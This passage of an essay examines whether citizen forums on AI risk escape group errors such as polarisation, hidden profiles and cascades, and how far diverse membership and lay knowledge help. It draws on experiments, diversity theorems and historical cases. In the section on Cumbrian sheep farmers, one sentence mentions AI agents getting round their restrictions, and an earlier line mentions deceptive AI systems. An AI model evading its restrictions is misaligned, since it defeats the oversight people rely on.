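The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and be seen, as at least as committed as the rest of the group to whatever it values. Someone who thought she was unusually worried about AI may find that everyone else in the group is just as worried. She then takes a more extreme position to keep her standing, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

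The best-known experiment on political questions took place in Colorado. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), which appears to cover the same exercises, adds that opinions within each camp also became more alike. This happened even when people gave their opinions anonymously, so they were not just saying what their group wanted to hear.

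The Boulder and Colorado Springs groups moved apart on the same questions. To the extent that such a question has a right answer, at least one side must have moved away from it. When like-minded groups on opposite sides both polarise, their shifts are therefore evidence of error in a way that one group's shift alone never is. According to the explanation from arguments, a member of a Boulder group probably heard several new points for the liberal position and few for the conservative one, and she had no way of knowing that a group 150 kilometres away was hearing the reverse.

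Evidence from 63 people doesn't carry much weight alone, but a much larger study found a related shift. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. The juries systematically awarded more than their median juror had favoured before the discussion. Schkade and colleagues attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that gives arguments for a higher award an advantage. Something similar could happen with AI risk, since it may be awkward to argue that a danger is overblown at a safety event, or that it is serious at a gathering of start-up founders. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

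Of these errors, polarisation best fits the premise about like-minded groups. Balanced evidence and a moderator can weaken or prevent it.

### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a problem whose best answer becomes clear only when group members pool facts that each holds alone. Suppose three members of a service club must recommend one of two safeguards for an AI system that their council wants to use on benefit claims. Under option A, a caseworker would review every refusal. Under option B, the council would publish an explanation of how the system works. All three know two merits of B, that it is cheap and that it has worked in a neighbouring town. Option A has three merits, but each member knows only one.

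| Member | Merit of A that only this member knows | Merits of B that everyone knows | Choice before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Caseworkers would catch medical letters that the system misreads | Cheap; worked in a neighbouring town | B |
| Accountant | The council already has the staff | Cheap; worked in a neighbouring town | B |
| Retired clerk | Many claimants never appeal, however wrong the refusal | Cheap; worked in a neighbouring town | B |

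Each member sees one reason for A and two for B. If all reasons count equally, all three would choose B in an immediate vote, and none of them would have reasoned badly from what they knew. But together they hold three reasons for A and two for B.

Discussion may not fix this, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each member has an even chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A merit of B, which all three know, comes up unless all of them leave it out, so its probability of coming up is 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight. A merit of A comes up only half the time, because only one member knows it. A member counts more merits for A than for B only after hearing both of the others' facts about A. In one discussion out of eight, all three members mention their facts about A, and everyone switches to A. In three out of eight, exactly two do, so the third member now prefers A, while the other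 two know two merits of each option and are undecided. In the other half of discussions, nobody ends up preferring A.

Stasser and Titus thought that real groups would do worse than chance for a further reason: people remember and mention the facts that support what they already prefer. They tested this on students at Miami University, who chose among three invented candidates for student president in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups every student read the full profiles. In others the experimenters divided A's good points among the students, so that each saw only two of the eight but all four bad points. In one version each student also saw all four of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. The members of each group still had the complete profiles between them.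 But the groups with divided information tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured at the start, and what members remembered afterwards suggested that discussion had preserved their one-sided views of the candidates instead of correcting them.

This result has held up far better than groupthink. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies from 25 years and found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of the facts that only some members knew. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same in groups of three choosing which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everybody already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected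 how well they chose.

Groups of experts can also favor information that all their members already have. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases, with some facts known to all three and others to only one. The teams were more likely to bring up the shared facts, and did so sooner.

Even when someone mentions a fact, the group may not use it. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list several reasons why groups fail at these tasks, including how much members must remember and their tendency to recall whatever supports their first choice. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group must treat information intensively enough and evenly enough, both in discussion and in members' private thinking. The accountant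 in the example could hear the nurse's point about misread letters and still discount it because it weighs against an option the accountant likes.

The main doubt is how often the trap occurs outside a laboratory. Experimenters create it on purpose, and they know the best answer because they wrote the facts. Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean only the option that the group's combined information supports, which may still be wrong. When the facts that everybody knows support the same option as the scattered ones, a group can discuss only the shared facts and still choose well. Nobody knows for how many questions about AI the shared and scattered facts support different answers, but relevant facts are certainly scattered among people who build the systems, people who use them at work and people who have lost something because of them.

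A group can miss a hidden profile only if its members know different things, so like-mindedness isn't the cause of this error. A group with varied knowledge has more to gain from discussion, but also more knowledge that can go unused.

### Information cascades

An information cascade begins when people state their views in turn and the later ones defer to the earlier ones, so the group never learns what the later ones know. This can happen even when everyone is reasoning well.

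A game with a box of balls shows this precisely. The box holds three balls, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red, and both mixtures are equally likely. Players take turns to draw a ball in secret, put it back and announce which mixture they think it is. The first player goes by the colour she drew. Suppose the second player also goes by his own ball, even if it is the other colour and the evidence is therefore even. If the first two players both announce "mostly red", the third should say "mostly red" whatever she draws, because two red draws and one blue still make the red mixture twice as likely as the blue. The fourth player therefore learns nothing about her ball from her announcement, so he and everyone after him should also say "mostly red" whatever they draw.

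The first two draws both mislead one time in nine. When they disagree, the process in effect starts again. Including those games, a line of 25 players ends up agreeing on the wrong mixture about 20 per cent of the time. If all 25 had shown their balls and gone with the more common colour, they would have been wrong about 4 per cent of the time. Adding players to the line hardly helps, since almost everyone after the first few only copies. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a game of this kind for money in the 1990s, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early announcements made copying rational.

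Unlike players in the game, people in conversation can give their reasons. A player who could say "I drew one red ball" would let the others count the evidence correctly. Cascades are therefore most likely when people announce only their conclusions, or when the first speakers seem to know much more than everybody else. Discussions of AI are prone to them. If a software engineer opens a meeting by calling loss of control science fiction, a hospital porter who has watched staff obey a plainly wrong scheduling program may decide that the engineer must know better and not mention it, even though his story is relevant evidence about how people give up control.

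People also go along with early speakers without believing them. In Leana's experiment, groups whose directive leaders stated a preferred solution early tended to accept it, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own solutions. Similarly, McCauley thought that some advisers in two of Janis's cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, had complied in public without being persuaded. This is more a reputational cascade than an informational one, because members are protecting their standing, and it can happen among people who barely know one another.

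The organisers of the February 2026 summit polled attendees only after giving them the memos, so a cascade could have formed. A poll taken before anyone had read the memos would have helped to show whether one did.

### Telling the errors apart in a discussion of AI

If twelve people discuss whether governments should stop companies from building more capable AI, and after forty minutes they all say yes, an observer can learn very little from the agreement alone. To tell whether groupthink or another group error produced it, the observer would need a record of who spoke and in what order, and each member's private answer, with reasons, written before and after the discussion.

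| Error | What the observer would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | The organiser gives a view at the start. Members soften or drop objections, mock critics and consider one option. | Members press objections, and the group spends time on them. |
| Group polarisation | Most members lean the same way beforehand. Nearly every new argument favours that side. Private answers end up firmer and closer together. | The first answers are split, or new arguments arrive on both sides. |
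| Hidden profile | Speakers repeat reasons that most people had written down. Reasons that only one person had written never come up. | Members air those single reasons and discuss them. |
| Cascade | People echo the first speakers and give no reasons of their own. Their earlier notes contain doubts that they never voice. | Later speakers bring new evidence or disagree. |

More than one error can occur in the same meeting. An organiser who starts by calling for a ban may set off a cascade, and members may then withhold facts that would have changed the result. Comparing members' private answers from before and after the meeting helps to tell the errors apart. If the answers have become more extreme, the discussion has persuaded people, for better or worse. If they have barely changed but the public vote was unanimous, members were going along with the group.

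A hostile observer could fit almost any agreeable meeting into the first row, which is roughly what went wrong with Janis's case studies. Checking what the notes contain is safer than judging whether the mood was friendly. Inviting a wider range of people will not prevent every error in the table. A mixed group is less likely to polarise, because it probably starts with arguments on both sides, but it can still follow the first confident speaker or leave one member's knowledge unused.

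Quick agreement is often sound. In the simplest case that Stasser and Titus describe, every member knows all seven points for A and all four for B. They agree on A before anyone speaks, and discussion can only reassure them that they have missed nothing. A group might agree within five minutes that a company's AI telephone agent should tell callers it is a machine. If the notes show that members had reached this view separately, from experiences as different as caring for a confused parent and running a shop, the speed is a sign that the question was easy. Somebody could still ask what would count against the rule, and if nobody can think of anything, the group may as well move on to something harder. A long meeting is no better evidence of a sound decision, since people can spend two hours telling one another what they all already knew.

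## How far diverse membership corrects a group's errors

Advocates of forums usually recommend a mixed membership to correct the errors of like-minded groups, and DemocracyNext and Chwalisz treat this as established. The evidence comes partly from mathematics and partly from experiments on crowds, juries and working teams. Much of it is about differences in how people think, while the recommendations are often about age, sex and ethnicity.

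### Four kinds of diversity

Demographic diversity is difference in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Diversity of occupation or sector is difference in the work people do and the kind of organisation they do it for. Diversity of opinion is difference in the answers people give before they discuss a question. Cognitive diversity is difference in what people know and how they reason, and the best-known theorem on diversity concerns this kind. The University of Michigan press release that announced the theorem, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, used "diversity" to mean differences in how people set up a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

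An organiser can ask about age, job and opinions on an application form, but can't learn how someone reasons from a simple question. In practice, organisers use diversity in those three as a sign of cognitive diversity. How well this works depends on the question the group is discussing.

A demographic trait is a fair sign of different knowledge when it has given people experiences that bear on the subject. A panel on AI voice scams would learn something from members in their eighties, because scammers telephone people of that age. Their age would probably help the panel little if it had to estimate when AI will do most bookkeeping. Demographic traits are usually a weak sign for numerical estimates. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes a study in which two psychologists gave people nine judgement tasks, such as predicting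 the points scored in a football game or the votes for presidential candidates, and then averaged the answers of eight people at a time. Socially mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate than uniform ones, but typically by a small margin, because people who shared a background already differed a good deal in their judgements.

Having different jobs is a better sign that people know different things when they learn the relevant facts at work. A benefits caseworker and a hospital porter have watched different computer systems fail. But a teacher and a shop steward who both learned about AI from the same documentary may know much the same things about loss of control.

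The range of opinion in a group is an unreliable sign of how varied its members' information and experience are. People at the February 2026 summit on existential risk disagreed widely after reading the same memos, and people with different experiences can arrive at the same view. Diversity of opinion is still useful because a group that starts out divided is less likely to polarise.

### The diversity prediction theorem

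Suppose four members of a union branch guess how many AI systems their city council uses. They say 10, 20, 40 and 50, and the true number is 28. Their average guess is 30.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from the average guess | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −18 | 324 | −20 | 400 |
| 20 | −8 | 64 | −10 | 100 |
| 40 | 12 | 144 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 22 | 484 | 20 | 400 |
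| Average | 2 | 254 | 0 | 250 |

Statisticians square errors so that overestimates and underestimates don't cancel and large mistakes count for more. The crowd's squared error is 2² = 4. The individuals' average squared error is 254, and the variance of their guesses, a measure of their spread, is 250. By the diversity prediction theorem, the crowd's squared error always equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, which here is 254 − 250 = 4.

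The proof takes a few lines. Call the true value t, the average guess c and any one guess x. The error x − t is the sum of two parts, x − c and c − t. Its square is therefore

(x − t)² = (x − c)² + (c − t)² + 2(x − c)(c − t).

Averaging both sides over all the members turns the left side into the average individual squared error. On the right, the first term becomes the variance of the guesses, and the second remains the crowd's squared error, which is the same for every member. The last term averages to zero because the guesses above c exceed it by as much in total as the guesses below c fall short. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

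Variance can't be negative, so the crowd is never less accurate than its members are on average. This holds whatever the true value is, even if nobody will learn it for decades. The crowd can still be less accurate than its best member, as it would have been if the true number had been 20.

The theorem doesn't imply that adding diversity reduces error, though people often read it that way. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that the equation holds whatever the relation between diversity and individual error, so a rise in variance may come with an equal or larger rise in individual error. If the member who guessed 50 had guessed 90, the variance would have risen from 250 to 950. The average individual squared error would have risen by more, to 1,094, and the crowd's squared error would have gone from 4 to 144. An organiser who recruits for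 a wide spread of guesses may be recruiting people whose guesses are further from the truth.

In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018), Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett, the psychologists who ran the nine judgement tasks, give three necessary conditions for social differences to help. People's social group must predict their judgement, the effect must be at least moderate, and the groups' averages must fall on either side of the truth. In the union branch, suppose the two low guesses came from young members and the two high ones from old members. The young average 15 and the old average 45, so the mixed average of 30 is closer to the true number, 28, than either group's. But if the true number were 60, both groups would have guessed too low, and the mixed crowd would have been out by 30, compared with 15 for the old members alone.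 Across seven survey studies, the three conditions were rarely met together.

### Why shared errors matter more than numbers

Averaging members' judgments removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares. How much it helps depends on the correlation between members' errors, r, which is 0 when one person's mistake doesn't help predict another's and 1 when they make exactly the same mistakes.

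Let each member's error have a variance of 1, and let every pair of members have the correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of 1, plus a contribution of r for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Taking the average divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n². The variance of the average error is therefore

(n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)r.

The first part shrinks as the group grows. The second grows towards r, so no group, however large, can get below r.

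| Members | Variance when r = 0.3 | Variance when r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If an organiser has twelve members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, recruiting 988 more people of the same kind reduces the variance of the group's average only from 0.36 to 0.30. Replacing some of the twelve so that the correlation drops to 0.1 would halve the original variance. Even five people with a correlation of 0.1 have a slightly lower variance than a thousand with 0.3.

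This is the best mathematical argument for recruiting across sectors instead of recruiting more people. When correlations are unequal, the formula still works if r is the average over all pairs. For example, a forum might have two people from each of six occupations, with errors that have a correlation of 0.3 between people in the same occupation and 0.08 between people in different ones. Six of the 66 pairs share an occupation, so the average is 0.1. These figures are invented, and no organiser could measure the real ones before a forum met. The argument also depends on people in different occupations getting their information from different places. If all twelve have heard the same exaggerated figure, they will all lean the same way, and averaging won't correct that, because the formula covers only errors that would cancel out over many questions.

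A less accurate member can improve a group's judgment if that member makes different errors from the rest. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three studies that had some people judge intuitively and others analytically. The errors of an intuitive and an analytical judge were less correlated than those of two people who judged the same way, and crowds that combined both kinds did better. In one study the analytical judges were individually more accurate, but adding intuitive judges still improved on a purely analytical crowd.

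### The Hong–Page theorem

People in a meeting can build on each other's proposals as well as average their guesses. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), now the standard reference for the claim that diversity beats ability. They treated a problem as a set of possible solutions of different value, and a problem solver as a rule that takes one solution and returns another that is at least as good.

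For example, three people are improving a draft rule on the use of AI in hiring. There are four possible drafts, A to D, and D is the best. The table shows what each person turns each draft into.

| Starting draft | Value | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Ana is the best individual, with an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with about 0.69 each for Ben and Cleo. But if she starts from A, she gets stuck at B. Ben can take B to C, and Ana can then take C to D. Together they reach the best draft from any starting point, whereas ten copies of Ana would still get stuck at B. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this kind of benefit superadditivity, meaning that tools can do more in combination than separately.

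The theorem needs these assumptions, some of which critics had to draw out of the original paper:

1. All members put the same value on every solution, no two solutions are equally good, and only one is best.
2. Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and nobody can improve on their own result by trying again.
3. No member can reach the best solution from every starting point.
4. From every solution except the best, some member can find an improvement.
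5. One member is better on average than all the others.
6. Members work in turn, each starting from where another stopped, until nobody can improve the result.
7. There is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each member.

Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N ≥ N₁ such that a group of N₁ problem solvers drawn at random does better together than the N₁ best individuals out of N drawn at random.

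The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy on the Hong-Page theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) quotes her argument at length. She argues that because nobody can predict which problems a country will face, nobody can choose the right experts in advance. In her view, the safest course is to include everyone on equal terms, because this brings in the most cognitive diversity. She concludes that randomly selected representatives should replace elected ones. She has described the theorem as showing that a random group of people who think differently does better than "a bunch of Einsteins".

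In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. In her illustration, the faces of a die represent six problem solvers, with number 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, so a random group of fifty contains all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best solution together. The "best" group is made up of the fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws. Number 1 will have come up well over fifty times, so all fifty are copies of number 1, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins only because it contains everyone, including the best individual. Thompson also remarks that ten people told to paint a house would not all paint the same wall, as identical programs would.

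Hong and Page illustrate their theorem with a firm that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between hiring twenty at random and hiring twenty of the highest scorers. Romaniega points out that the theorem doesn't cover that choice. It compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to include everyone needed to beat that applicant. Landemore's version assumes that many Einsteins are worth no more than one, and that assumption already decides the result. To show how much depends on the assumptions, Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, in which an able but less varied group beats a fully varied one that is slightly less able. Romaniega claims no social relevance for that result either.

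Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which is harder to dismiss. They assigned random values to 2,000 points, and each solver searched for high values using an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, which gives 6,840 possible solvers. Ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. Groups she built to have the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

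Other researchers have replied to this part of the critique, and Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, considers their replies adequate. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares lists place by place, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. In one reply, Daniel Singer proposed measuring how many of the available steps a group's members cover between them. On that measure, Thompson's groups may not have been especially diverse.

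A more damaging criticism is that the "best" solvers in the simulation did not succeed repeatedly, as experts do. Two later papers from one group of researchers showed this, according to Duijf. When values change smoothly from one point to the next, skill carries over, and groups of the best performers tend to beat diverse groups. They can lose again if the pool of available steps is larger. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

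The example of Ana and Ben still shows that a stuck group needs somebody who can see an improvement the others can't, and that this person need not be the strongest individual. This is a reason to add people with different perspectives to a group of experts, but it doesn't prove that a random group without the experts would do better.

### Applying the theorems to AI risk

A forum on AI risk often debates a yes-or-no question, which Hong and Page's model wasn't designed for. Duijf built a model in which each member consults a few sources of information that are right with a certain probability. In one example there are eighteen sources, and three people consult three each. If four sources are right 90 per cent of the time and the rest half the time, a group of experts who consult only the best four is right far more often than a more diverse group. If those four are right 60 per cent of the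 time and the others 59, the diverse group does better. Three people with no sources in common can pool nine, and a majority of the nine is right about 71 per cent of the time. The three experts have only four sources between them and are right about 65 per cent of the time, if they settle ties by tossing a coin.

In Duijf's larger simulations, with nine members and five sources each, varied teams were more accurate than teams of experts when sources were right about 70 per cent of the time or more on average, and less accurate when the figure was 60 per cent or less. The experts used so many of the same sources that, when members shared only their opinions, an expert team was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. Duijf infers that organisers of small citizens' assemblies should put expertise before diversity, because studies of voters suggest that ordinary people's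 political judgement is in the lower range. But those studies are about people who have not spent several weekends learning about a question. Organisers can also make the sources more reliable by checking the evidence they provide, which favours a varied group in Duijf's model.

Duijf, like Hong and Page, assumes that a best answer exists. Some questions about AI have one, even if nobody will know it for years. One example is how many people will lose their jobs to AI in the next five years, and the diversity prediction theorem applies to it as to any other estimate. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that diversity has mattered more than individual ability in earlier studies of estimates, while ability has mattered more for difficult technical problems. Whether a particular test would detect a deceptive AI system is closer to a technical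 problem, so a group of twelve varied citizens shouldn't expect to settle it by pooling their views.

The larger obstacle is the assumption that everyone values the solutions alike. If a forum discusses a proposal to delay more capable AI systems by five years, a patient hoping for a new drug and an illustrator losing commissions may agree on every fact and still rank the options in opposite orders. There would then be no single best draft for them to reach. Averaging their preferences may be a fair compromise, but it does not correct an error, because neither of them has made one.

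Hong and Page also assume that members recognise an improvement as soon as somebody proposes it. That's reasonable for a proof, or for software that either runs or doesn't. People who discuss how to keep AI systems under human control can rarely tell whether a new safeguard would work, so a good suggestion may fail to persuade anyone. The theorem therefore applies best to smaller tasks inside a forum, such as finding gaps in a proposed rule. If a member points out that a rejected job applicant would have no way to appeal, the others can see the gap at once, whatever they think about AI in general.

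### How a dissimilar member changes a discussion

Experiments on real groups suggest a benefit that these models leave out, because people may behave differently in a mixed group. In the best-known study, *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Samuel Sommers recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty, and formed 29 mock juries of six. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White and two Black members. Each jury watched a half-hour summary of a Black man's trial for sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

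| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.14 | 7.28 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.79 | 2.07 |

The additional case facts in mixed juries came mainly from White jurors, who each raised an average of 5.27 new facts there and 4.32 in all-White juries. Black jurors raised more issues about race. White jurors also made fewer mistakes in mixed juries. Someone mentioned racism in five of the all-White juries, and each time another juror objected to the subject. Jurors objected in only two of the nine mixed juries where someone mentioned it.

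Some of the difference appeared before the jurors had discussed the case. They could see who was in their group when they cast a private first vote, and 50.5 per cent of White jurors in all-White juries voted guilty, compared with 33.8 per cent of White jurors in mixed juries. Sommers suspects that the presence of Black jurors reminded White jurors to avoid prejudice and so made them follow the evidence more carefully, but he did not test this explanation.

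The results are good evidence about the quality of discussion but weak evidence about the quality of decisions, because only one jury convicted and Sommers couldn't compare verdicts. The mixed juries talked for longer, but they covered no more facts per minute than the others. Their accuracy is more impressive, since they made less than half as many errors per minute. Race plainly mattered in the trial, so the explanation about prejudice may not apply to a discussion of AI. An engineer who expects to sit beside a warehouse worker might take more care over claims about warehouses, but nobody has shown this.

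Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale found a similar effect with a less sensitive difference. They gave a murder mystery to groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority, who had five minutes together before a fourth student joined them. Groups were more likely to name the right culprit if the newcomer came from a different one, especially if one or two of the original three already agreed with the newcomer. The researchers thought that people find it uncomfortable to side with an outsider against their friends, so they look harder at the reasons for the disagreement. Members of groups with an outsider were nevertheless less confident of their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well, so an organiser who judges a forum by how satisfied people felt could easily prefer the less accurate group.

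In another experiment, traders sat briefly in a room with the others in their market, then bought and sold imaginary property online. *Hidden figures*, a paper on diversity in science, reports that prices fitted the true values 58 per cent better in ethnically mixed markets than in uniform ones. The traders couldn't see who was making an offer, and all of them had the information needed to value the properties, so the mixed markets had no obvious advantage in knowledge. The experimenters thought that people in uniform markets trusted one another's prices too readily, much as people in a cascade copy the first speakers. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes the prices as a way for traders to share and combine their assessments. The traders in mixed markets may have done this more carefully.

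Sommers put two Black jurors in each mixed jury because a person who is alone in a group is more likely to keep quiet and give in to pressure. A forum with one trade unionist, one pensioner and one nurse looks diverse, but each of them may feel like the odd one out. Recruiting two people from each background reduces variety somewhat, since two nurses will share some errors, but makes the forum more likely to hear what nurses know.

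### Diversity in working teams

If diversity generally improved group judgement, more diverse teams should perform better at work. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (2024), Wallrich, Opara and colleagues pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports, which they found by searching in 13 languages. They measured the correlation between a team's diversity and its performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and decided in advance that anything below 0.1 was too small to matter.

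| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree | 0.020 |
| Job-related | Function, time in the organisation | 0.042 |
| All kinds | | 0.024 |

All four are positive but far below the threshold. A correlation of 0.024 means that diversity accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in performance. The figure for demographic diversity may be too high, because Wallrich and colleagues found signs that negative results were less likely to be published. An earlier review, from 2012, found a small positive link between job-related diversity and performance, and none for demographic differences. Another, from 2021, found that differences in personality, values and culture were associated with more conflict and had no link to performance.

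The average correlation between diversity and performance is near zero, but Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation would lie between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80 per cent of settings. Some studies of American federal agencies have linked ethnic diversity with better performance, and others with worse. Wallrich and colleagues found somewhat higher average correlations for research and development teams (0.058) and for tasks that called for creativity (0.056). Cognitive and job-related diversity, but not demographic diversity, also had a more positive correlation with performance when tasks were complex. Discussing AI risk is complex and partly creative, so a forum might benefit more from diversity than most groups do, though even these higher correlations are small.

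The pooled analysis is a poor test of the kind of cognitive diversity that matters for forums. Wallrich and colleagues had to rely mostly on studies that measured it by education, and two managers with different degrees may reason alike. Top management teams supplied 43 per cent of the results, and a company's profits depend on much besides how well its directors discuss things. Most of these correlations also don't show what caused what. The jury and murder-mystery experiments are closer to what happens in a forum, but they are few and small, and Sommers himself describes their conditions as ideal for diversity. The jurors were equally qualified, had a complex task, and could not leave.

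Members of a civic group can leave, so it matters whether they enjoy taking part. Sommers cites a study in which White participants enjoyed a brainstorming task less in a racially mixed group, even though the mixed groups produced better ideas. *Synergy from diversity* (2020), a review written for managers, says research on teams suggests that the benefits of diversity take effort, although organisations tend to assume that hiring a varied workforce is enough. Some older studies found that the strain of working in a mixed group fades as members get used to one another, which would favour several meetings over one. Wallrich and colleagues expected the same but found that how long a team had been together made little difference.

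## What people without expertise can contribute

A varied membership improves a forum only if the members without expertise have something to add and can understand what specialists tell them. The case for forums on AI risk therefore depends on its fourth premise, that people without expertise can judge the questions well enough if they have evidence and time. Judging the questions involves several abilities, and people may have some without others.

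Suppose a forum considers whether a power company should let AI agents run part of the electricity grid. Members could weigh values by deciding how much risk of a blackout they would accept for cheaper electricity. They could supply local or occupational knowledge. A former control-room operator, for example, might describe how little attention people pay to a system that has worked perfectly for months. Members could also question experts' assumptions by asking why the engineers think a person could take over within a minute, or forecast the chance of a serious failure in the next five years.

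Once the consequences of a blackout are clear, specialists have no better claim than anyone else to say how much it should matter. A forum can draw on an operator's knowledge of the job only if an operator takes part. Participants need confidence to ask good questions and some learning to follow the answers. When researchers have scored forecasts against what happened, ordinary members of the public have done badly.

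### The deficit model and the Cumbrian sheep farmers

In the 1980s, many British scientists and officials believed that people distrusted science because they didn't understand it. Critics called this belief the deficit model. It implies that more information will bring more acceptance, and that lay people attend meetings about a technology in order to be taught.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which government scientists misjudged local conditions. In May 1986, heavy rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government first said there was nothing to worry about, then in June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep. Its scientists expected the sheep to be clear of caesium within weeks because they had relied on what happens in clay soils, which bind caesium. The acid peat of the Cumbrian hills doesn't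 bind it, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. Some farms stayed under restrictions until 2012.

Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had knowledge the scientists needed. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would keep caesium out of the sheep. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored the warning and later gave up the experiment for that reason. The farmers' distrust also came from experience, not ignorance of physics. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant, where officials had been secretive about a serious fire in 1957, and they had just watched the government's confident predictions fail.

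Two other sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, later pointed out that the farmers were experts on sheep and hills who had no formal qualifications, so their success is little evidence of what a person picked at random could have told the scientists. On AI risk, a nurse who works with a diagnostic program every day is in the farmers' position, as is a claims handler who overrules a fraud detector, but most members of a mini-public are not. For loss of control, people like the farmers are harder to find, because few people outside the laboratories have watched an AI agent get round its restrictions. Many more have watched colleagues defer to a machine they knew was wrong, and that experience is relevant to whether human oversight would work.

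### The citizen board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The fullest precedent for lay judgement of a frightening new technology is the 1976 debate over recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. This research joins genes from different organisms, and some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. When Harvard University planned a special facility for the work, Cambridge City Council held two packed public hearings in June and July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and set up a review board.

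Its membership was disputed from the start. The city manager explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He rejected this because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted knowledgeable scientists because the experiments were so complex. He instead appointed citizens with no stake in the research, including a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a physician and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy and later wrote a history of the controversy. The group was hand-picked and well educated, and far from a random sample of the city.

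The board spent more than 100 hours on the question over about four months. Members heard scientists from both sides and staged a mock trial in which advocates argued the case. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funded it, with extra safeguards. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, with the least physical containment, to P4, and the dispute in Cambridge was mainly about P3. The board's additions included a stricter rule on the biological material that P3 laboratories could use, meant to make bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

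According to The Harvard Crimson, the board's chairman said that these safeguards came from the reports of other groups that had studied the research. The members compared the proposals and decided which to require. Choosing among proposals takes less skill than designing containment, and it is more realistic to expect of a forum.

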